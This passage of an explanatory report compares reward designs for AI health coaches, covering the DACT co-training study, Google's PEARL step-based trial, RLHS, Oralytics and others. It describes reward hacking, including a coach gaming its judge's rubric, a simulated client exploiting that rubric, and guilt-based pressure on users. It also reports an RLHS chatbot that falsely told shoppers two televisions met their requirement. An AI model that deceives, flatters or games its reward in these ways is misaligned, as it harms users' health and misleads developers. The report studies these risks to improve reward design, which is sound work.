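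Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly giving some people a feature that raises engagement, then checking whether their behaviour changes. One trial in the review came close to this by comparing an automated programme with and without phone calls from a coach. More people shared data from their activity trackers in the group with calls, though the difference did not last. Steps and active minutes fell in both groups.

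Loughnane and colleagues also found that researchers measured engagement in so many ways that the studies were hard to compare. Only 13 of the 35 studies reported satisfaction. Completion rates for most of the chatbots were around 90%, but a few studies had far lower figures. In one, fewer than 10% of users completed a single topic, and only 56% of the more than 7,000 people who had downloaded the app had opened it.

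### A year of learning from engagement

In the longest trial comparing automated with human coaching, the software learned from a signal similar to whether users continue a conversation, though it did not use a language model. Mathioudakis and colleagues assigned 368 American adults with prediabetes (raised blood sugar that often leads to diabetes) to an app or a programme led by human coaches. According to the Timmerman Report, the researchers said the app used reinforcement learning to find out "which prompts, timing, and content elicited greater user engagement".

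If rewarding engagement always ruined a health programme, this one should have failed. It did about as well as the human coaches. After 12 months, 31.7% of the people referred to the app and 31.9% of those referred to human coaches had met the official benchmarks for lowering diabetes risk, as Patient Care Online's *AI Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Intervention Matches Human Coaching in Landmark Trial* reports. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a review from October 2026, provides more detail:

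| | App | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed the programme | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Median physical activity at 12 months | 210.5 minutes a week | 174.4 minutes a week |
| Lost at least 5% of body weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |

The app was much better at getting people to start and finish, but almost the same share of each group met the benchmarks, which were the main outcome. App users reported or recorded more activity, the result most relevant to Dana, but slightly fewer of them lost much weight.

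This is somewhat encouraging for companies that want to learn from engagement. The app chose which messages to send and when. It could not tell users they were right to rest or agree to halve their goals, so it had fewer ways to please people that would harm their health. The trial also had no group without a programme, so it can't show how much either programme helped.

### Six months later

Gains often shrink after the first weeks. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a trial with 7,711 people, which is large enough to track a small effect. In the first month, people whose assistant used reinforcement learning added 286 more steps a day than the control group. In the second month, the advantage fell to 201 steps, a drop of about 30%. Two months of data aren't enough to determine whether the effect would level off or disappear.

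Potel and Kumashiro describe a ten-week pilot in which a rule-based digital coach increased physical activity, but the gains did not last when people used the coach on their own, without support. They also cite a long trial with children on diets in which adding AI to the counselling did not improve sustained weight loss. They suspect that part of the early enthusiasm in such studies is a novelty effect, meaning that people respond well to a chatbot because it is new.

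Some chatbot trials have run longer, mostly on smoking. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), a review of 33 studies, compares a 24-week trial with a 48-week one. Chatbot users' odds of having quit smoking were 0.84 times the control group's in the shorter trial and 1.01 times in the longer one. Neither trial found a clear benefit from the chatbot, and the margins of error overlap almost completely (0.31 to 1.37, and 0.18 to 1.84), so the difference is weak evidence for the review's interpretation that longer programmes work better.

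The table lists how long the main trials kept measuring.

| Trial | Software | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* | Language-model career coach | 2 weeks |
| Jörke and colleagues | Language-model health coach | 4 weeks, as the coaching ended |
| *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* | Exercise assistant | 2 months |
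| Silacci and colleagues | Language-model exercise partner | 6 months, of which 3 were without the partner |
| Mathioudakis and colleagues | App without a language model | 12 months, as the programme ended |

No trial seems to have followed users of a language-model health coach for six months after they first changed their behaviour. The Lausanne study comes closest, but Alex was not a coach, and the students with Alex gained no more than those walking alone, so they had no extra gain to maintain. The diabetes trial lasted long enough, but its participants still had the app when it ended.

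New trials may supply some of the missing evidence. *MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of a digital assistant designed to make adults more active, and Jörke and colleagues call for a study of hundreds of people lasting between several months and a year. If such a study lost people as fast as the Lausanne trial did, it would need to recruit about 770 to finish with the 352 required to detect a small effect.

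## Rewards based on coaching skill, behaviour or later judgement

No trial of a language-model health coach has produced six-month outcomes yet. Until one does, a company that distrusts thumbs-up votes could reward coaching skill, measured activity, or the opinions users give later, once they have seen the results. Researchers have tested versions of all three, but they have tested only the first on a coach that writes its own replies.

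| Reward | What it measures | When it arrives | How a coach could raise it without helping | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill score | How closely a reply follows motivational interviewing (MI) | Seconds | Using phrases the judge likes | Simulated clients |
| Activity | Steps after a message | Hours to a day | Guilt, or asking too much | Large trial with messages from a fixed bank |
| Feelings about activity | Whether the user likes being active | A week | Suggesting only the easiest walks | Simulation, with a trial planned |
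| Later rating of advice | Satisfaction once the outcome is known | Weeks, for a coach | Persuading the user that things went well | Shopping advice |
| Minimum rating | Whether users find the coach acceptable | Seconds | Doing just enough to pass | Proposal only |
| Mixed reward | Several of the above | Depends on the parts | Improving the easy part at the expense of the important one | Toothbrushing prompts |

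### A coach and a client that train each other

Long, Fu and colleagues at the University of Utah built DACT, which trains a coach and a simulated client together (*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, 2026). Both start from the open model Qwen2.5-32B and first learn from 3,000 coaching conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both sides. They then train against each other for 13 rounds.

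In each round, the two models hold three conversations that branch like trees. At the coach's fourth turn it drafts three replies, and the client answers each of them in three ways. The same thing happens at the coach's sixth turn, so one conversation ends up with 81 different paths. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, acts as the judge and marks every coach reply in three steps:

1. It classifies the client's state as engaged, ambivalent, resistant, emotional or merely giving information.
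2. It labels each sentence of the reply with one of 17 functions. Six are good MI practice, such as a double-sided reflection, and three are neutral. The other eight are errors, including unsolicited advice, planning too early and reassurance.
3. It writes out its reasons, then scores the reply from 1 to 5 for cultivating change talk, softening sustain talk and empathy.

A score of 3 is neutral, and even a 2 means a mistake that a trained practitioner would object to. Scores depend heavily on the client's state. A good question about reasons for changing can score a 5 for change talk if the client is engaged, but only a 1 or 2 if the client is upset and the coach hasn't acknowledged it.

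Under the rubric, a coach that "reassures, cheerleads, bypasses emotion, or subtly pressures" scores 2 for softening sustain talk, so the reply that told Dana resting was the right call and she was doing really well would score badly, however many users liked it. The reply that asked about Thursday might do no better, because it contains three questions and stacking questions like an interrogator scores 1. A coach trained this way would probably repeat both sides of what Dana said and ask one question. The training wouldn't particularly encourage it to add "Shall we look at how Thursday went when we talk next Friday?", because none of the three scores rewards arranging to check on a commitment.

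### Ranking replies without weights

A question may look unremarkable until the client gives a revealing answer. Long and colleagues therefore pass later scores back up the tree, separately for change talk, sustain talk and empathy:

total = score of this reply + 0.5 × average total of the replies that follow

If a reply scores 4 for change talk and the coach's next replies have an average total of 6.2, its own total is 4 + 3.1, or 7.1. (This halves later scores once per coach turn, which is how the paper defines a step. Its published formula, taken literally, halves them again at each client message.)

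Suppose the coach has drafted three replies to the same message, with these invented totals:

| Reply | Change talk | Sustain talk | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| B | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| C | 7.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

DACT ranks one reply above another only if it is at least as good on every total and better on at least one (Pareto dominance). A ties with B on sustain talk and is better on the other two totals, so A and B become a training pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes A more likely relative to B.

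C beats A on change talk and empathy but loses on sustain talk, so DACT can't rank them and discards the comparison. Adding the totals would put C ahead by 20.5 to 20.3, but counting sustain talk twice would put A ahead by 26.7 to 26.5. Long and colleagues know of no principled clinical basis for choosing such weights, and their rule doesn't need them. However, the coach learns nothing from comparisons in which one reply is much better in two respects and slightly worse in the third. B and C can't be ranked either, so these three drafts yield only one ranked pair. In practice, each round produced about 50 to 70 pairs out of a possible 90.

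The client learns from the same trees with the preferences reversed. It learns to prefer messages that lead to lower coaching scores, so it becomes harder to coach as the coach improves.

### A good score from a familiar judge

Long and colleagues compared the trained coach with GPT-5.5, whose prompt included the scoring rubric. Each coach talked with four kinds of simulated client, and the judge scored 100 replies for each kind. In the table, "Errors" is the share of sentences with one of the eight error labels.

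| Simulated client | DACT, average score | GPT-5.5 with rubric, average score | DACT, errors | GPT-5.5 with rubric, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client from DACT's eighth round | 4.25 | 3.33 | 0.4% | 16.2% |
| Emotional | 4.21 | 4.14 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Resistant | 3.88 | 3.79 | 0.7% | 25.5% |
| Ambivalent | about 4.6 | 4.69 | 0.0% | about 2% |
| Average | 4.24 | 3.99 | 0.33% | 12.54% |

DACT leads by 0.25 points overall, but nearly all of that lead comes from the client it trained with. Averaged over the other three, its lead is only about 0.03, and GPT-5.5 does slightly better than DACT with ambivalent clients, the group Dana belongs to. The fall in errors is much more convincing because it holds for all four clients. Before DPO, 25% of the coach's sentences were errors.

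Training the client also seems to matter. When the researchers trained only the coach, the coach's score against the round-eight client stalled at about 3.1, compared with 4.25 for the full system after 12 rounds. This test favours the full system, though, because its coach had practised with clients of that kind.

The more serious problem is that the same judge, with the same rubric, supplied both the training signal and the test scores. OpenAI had a similar problem when it used thumbs-up votes in training and then in its A/B tests. DACT's coach may have become better at MI, or its improvement may partly be in what GPT-5.4-mini scores as MI. The second explanation is a real possibility because the Google study of five coaches found almost no agreement between experts and an automatic rater on MI.

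To check the judge, Long and colleagues had a trained practitioner compare 80 pairs of replies without seeing the judge's scores. The practitioner agreed with the judge's preference on 62 pairs (77.5%), compared with about 50% expected from guessing. But the researchers had given the practitioner the rubric and picked the pairs with the largest score gaps, which should be the easiest to rank. Agreement fell from 90% in round three to 65% in round nine, then rose to 75% in round twelve. The researchers suspect that the differences between replies became subtler as the coach improved. If so, the judge is least reliable when the coach is already good. No human expert scored the finished coach's conversations.

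### What the client learned to do

The simulated client exploited a weakness in the rubric. At first, the judge classified 13.5% of its messages as emotional and 80% as ambivalent. By round eight, 82.5% were emotional and 14% ambivalent. The rubric makes it hard for a coach to score well for change talk with an emotional client, so the client could easily lower the coach's scores by becoming upset. Some practice with upset clients is useful, but a coach trained mainly on them might respond to Dana's ordinary complaint about work as if she were in distress.

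The simulation also leaves out most of what a coach does over time. Each conversation ends after eight coach turns, with a client the coach has never met, so there are no earlier promises to follow up on. The reward doesn't depend on whether anyone exercises. Even among human counsellors, the studies pooled by Magill and colleagues found only weak links between skill and how clients talked, and between how clients talked and how they later behaved. DACT's judge also rewards reflecting users' words back to them, which people who tried Aimi disliked, so a coach could score well on this rubric and still irritate its users.

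### Paying for steps

A company can reward what people do after a conversation instead of judging the conversation itself. Google tried this with short messages in the Fitbit app. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which enrolled 13,463 unpaid participants in the United States for 60 days in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive no messages, random messages, messages based on their survey answers about what stopped them exercising, or messages chosen by a learning algorithm.

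All the messages came from the same bank, which behavioural experts had written or approved. The algorithm chose one of six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, and sent the message in the morning or the afternoon. Its reward was the relative change in steps over the 24 hours after the message, compared with that person's usual steps for that time of day on a weekday or weekend. If Dana normally took 5,000 steps in such a period and now took 5,500, the reward would be 0.1. The algorithm chose the option it estimated to be best 70 or 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random, to keep learning about the alternatives.

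Comparing people with their own past is sensible, because a reward based on total steps would credit the algorithm for messages that happened to go to people who already walked a lot.

The table shows how many more daily steps the algorithm's group gained than each of the others.

| Compared with | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | +296 | +210 |
| Random messages | +218 | +147 |
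| Messages matched to the survey | +238 | +135 |

All three differences were statistically significant in the first month. In the second month, only the comparison with no messages was significant. It was not one of the four main comparisons, none of which was significant. The comparison with random messages is the best test of the reward because both groups received a message every day. Of the 210 extra steps in the second month, 63 were associated with receiving any messages and 147 with having the algorithm choose them. Walking 147 steps takes about a minute and a half at an ordinary pace.

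This evidence is still better than the evidence for any other reward discussed here. It comes from thousands of people in daily life, and the estimates consistently favour the algorithm. However, the trial lasted only two months, so it doesn't provide evidence about maintenance.

### Where ratings were still useful

Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The algorithm's reward was based on steps, and it received these votes only as information about the person. They were not among its most influential inputs. Even so, the algorithm sent about 10% more messages about ability than random choice did. These were among the messages users liked most, so rewarding steps did not lead to scolding messages.

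The votes also helped reveal a problem with messages about using one's surroundings. These got the worst ratings, and written comments suggest that some relied on stairs or pavements that users didn't have nearby. The survey-matched group received many of these messages. A thumbs-down on such a message is easier to interpret than a small change in steps, so a company that trains on behaviour would still want to read its users' complaints.

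The exit survey is harder to trust, because only 28% of participants answered it and 48.9% of the people who had received no messages said they would recommend the messages to someone starting to exercise. The figure was 77.6% in the algorithm's group and 74.0% among those who got random messages.

### Noise and missing people

Step counts vary for many reasons unrelated to coaching, including weather, illness and errands. Judging from the trial's margins of error, Lee and colleagues would have needed roughly 4,800 people per group to detect a 147-step difference reliably, but they had about 1,900. A small coaching company that used step counts as a reward could easily end up training its model on random variation.

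Measuring steps sooner after a message excludes some unrelated activity, but not all of it. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) gives early results for eight people whose phones suggested activities at chosen times. Their average steps in the following half hour changed by between −38 and +243 compared with a first week without suggestions. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of that change the suggestions caused. A half-hour measure would also miss Dana's evening walk if the coach asked about it at lunchtime.

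Missing data can bias the reward as well as add noise to it. Lee and colleagues analysed only the 7,711 enrolled people who had enough recorded steps before the study and in both months. That is reasonable for estimating steps, but a company that calculated rewards this way would leave out people who took off their trackers because the coach annoyed them.

### Can a model predict what people will do?

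A new coaching app has no data on how its users respond. Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, tested whether language models could generate the missing data. They used four earlier studies, three on stopping smoking and one on mental well-being. For example, a model would simulate a smoker who was confident about preparing to quit but didn't think it was important, and who had just received feedback from a person. It then predicted how much effort the smoker would put into the next activity and how their attitudes would change.

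Training an algorithm on these predictions worked better than choosing at random or choosing the worst action. In one study, the best model's predictions led to choices almost as good as those learned from real data. The best models also predicted about as well as human volunteers who had the same descriptions. But 40 to 200 real responses per action were enough to outperform every model and the volunteers. Generating more than about 200 simulated responses hardly helped.

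The models were small or mid-sized ones from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the volunteers had similar results, which suggests the task is hard partly because a short description doesn't contain enough information to predict what someone will do. For a coaching company, simulated users seem useful for rejecting bad ideas before launch, but a poor substitute for the first few hundred real users. The same caution applies to DACT's simulated clients.

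Most of the behaviour measures in these studies were also self-reported. People rated their own effort from 0 to 10, or said whether they had completed a challenge. If people find it easier to tell a coach they completed a challenge than to admit they didn't, a reward based on their answers could favour coaches that people feel they must please.

### When steps become pressure

The Fitbit algorithm could not learn to shame people because it could only choose among approved messages, but a language-model coach could write anything. If the coach told Dana it would be sad to hear she had missed Thursday, and she walked an extra 500 steps out of guilt, the message would count as a success under a 24-hour reward. Self-determination theory predicts that motivation from guilt won't last, but the reward would come too early to reflect that.

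Walking more is also the wrong goal on some days. A coach that persuades Dana to walk on a swollen knee would get a higher reward than one that tells her to rest it. So a company using activity as a reward should probably give no extra reward for activity beyond the amount users agreed to, count it as a failure of the coaching when users leave, and have reviewers check for coercive messages. Nobody has tested these proposals together in a health coach.

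### Asking again once the outcome is known

Another option is to keep ratings but ask for them later. The best test so far is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained two versions of a small Llama model to give shopping advice, with a language model playing the customers. One version was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after the simulated customer learned whether the product did what they wanted.

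The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
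| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots. A company that looked only at these ratings would have had no reason to choose the honest one. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions met the 8K requirement when neither did.

Liang and colleagues' explanation is that someone who rates advice on the spot is partly predicting how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by making false promises. Once the rater has seen the outcome, a false promise no longer raises the rating.

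If a coach asked Dana after six weeks whether its question about Thursday had been useful, she might have forgotten the question. Even if she remembered it, she couldn't know how much she would have walked with a different coach, whereas a buyer can check whether a television has 8K resolution. People who have quit are also less likely to answer, so the replies would come mainly from those who stayed.

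The coach could also raise Dana's later rating by telling her, during the six weeks before it, that one walk was a great achievement. In the shopping experiment, by contrast, the information about the product did not come from the chatbot. Dana would need to see her record of walks, without the coach's commentary, before giving her opinion.

Liang and colleagues avoided waiting for real outcomes by simulating them during training. For a coach, this would require a model that can predict whether Dana keeps walking, and the results from Albers and colleagues are a reason to doubt such predictions.

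### Rating the walk instead of the coach

In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the reward is how people feel about being physically active, which they report each week on a 12-item questionnaire. These ratings are much closer to the satisfaction with results in Rothman's theory than ratings of the coach are. The planned trial, ADAPT, will follow 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients for 36 weeks, and software will learn when to send activity suggestions to about half of them.

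The software decides twice a day from Monday to Saturday whether to send a suggestion, so 12 decisions share one weekly answer. Suggestions might make people feel better about activity within a week, but too many could make the app seem less useful and do harm a week or more later. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate the app's perceived usefulness separately, from survey answers and signs such as how often people open it. One version of their reward is:

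weekly reward = feeling about activity next week + 0.9 × usefulness next week − usefulness this week

This reward includes terms for how useful the software is, or at least seems, but they mostly cancel over time. Each week counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and whatever the software gains when usefulness rises, it loses the following week. After 36 weeks, only the starting value, which the software can't affect, and about 2% of the final value remain. Usefulness therefore gives the software an early hint about whether it is doing well without becoming a separate goal. The same method could let a coach learn from thumbs-up votes without trying to earn them, though no one appears to have tried it.

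The hint alone was not enough. Liu and colleagues simulated the trial using data from 28 people in an earlier study, and most versions of the software did no better than sending suggestions at random. The version that did better also divided the weekly reward among the 12 decisions, based on people's steps and daily feelings after each one. Its gain was small in the simulation closest to the real data.

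This reward also has a loophole, because a gentle ten-minute stroll may feel better than a climb. A coach that kept Dana on strolls might improve her feelings about activity without ever getting her up the hill.

### Ratings as a minimum standard

A company could also require a minimum approval rate without rewarding the coach for exceeding it. In the earlier invented example, replies that eased the goal got 80% approval, and 35% of users were still exercising after 12 weeks. Replies that left the goal unchanged got 70% approval, and 50% of users were still exercising. If the company required 70% approval and otherwise rewarded exercise, the coach would never ease the goal. If it required 75%, the coach would have to ease the goal half the time, and the share still exercising would fall to 42.5%.

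So the company would need a reason for the threshold it chose, such as that people start leaving when ratings fall below it. An average can also hide a group that hates the coach, as in the estimates by Ozolcer and Bae, so the company would have to check the threshold separately for different kinds of user. The company would still need a good main reward, because a minimum rating can only rule coaches out.

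### Mixing rewards

Adding rewards together is simpler, but the weights then decide what the coach learns. Suppose the company in the same example gives ratings a weight of w and 12-week exercise the rest. Easing the goal gains 0.10 on ratings and loses 0.15 on exercise, so it pays only if:

0.10 × w > 0.15 × (1 − w)

This is true when w is above 0.6. With equal weights, the coach would learn to leave the goal unchanged. But that depends on having the 12-week results. If the company replaced them with a skill score that barely distinguished the two replies, even a small weight on ratings could teach the coach to ease the goal. In Meta's experiment with hearts, helpfulness fell even though it had the larger weight, so adding a second reward does not always protect the quality it measures.

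Researchers have used a mixed reward in a real health programme, though a simpler one than coaching. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, wanted an app called Oralytics to learn when to send messages encouraging people to brush their teeth. Its reward was:

reward = brushing quality − cost of sending too many messages

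Brushing quality is the number of seconds spent brushing, minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the cap keeps the app from encouraging people to brush too much. The penalty applies only when the app messages someone who has recently received many messages. For people who already brush well, it starts when they have received messages at about half of the recent opportunities, and a further penalty applies to everyone at about 80%. The researchers expected too many messages to make people stop responding, an effect that the reward for a single brushing session would not capture.

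*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes using this design with 79 dental patients for 70 days each. With only 140 decisions per person, the app could not learn much about each patient, so it learned one set of rules for everybody. A coach that trained on exercise would also have to choose between individual and shared rules, and it would have fewer occasions to learn from, since Dana plans to walk only twice a week.

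A similar reward for Dana's coach could count the minutes she walked each week, up to the 40 she had agreed to, and subtract a penalty for sending too many messages. Because the reward would count minutes rather than the share of the plan she completed, cutting the plan to one walk would halve the coach's maximum reward.
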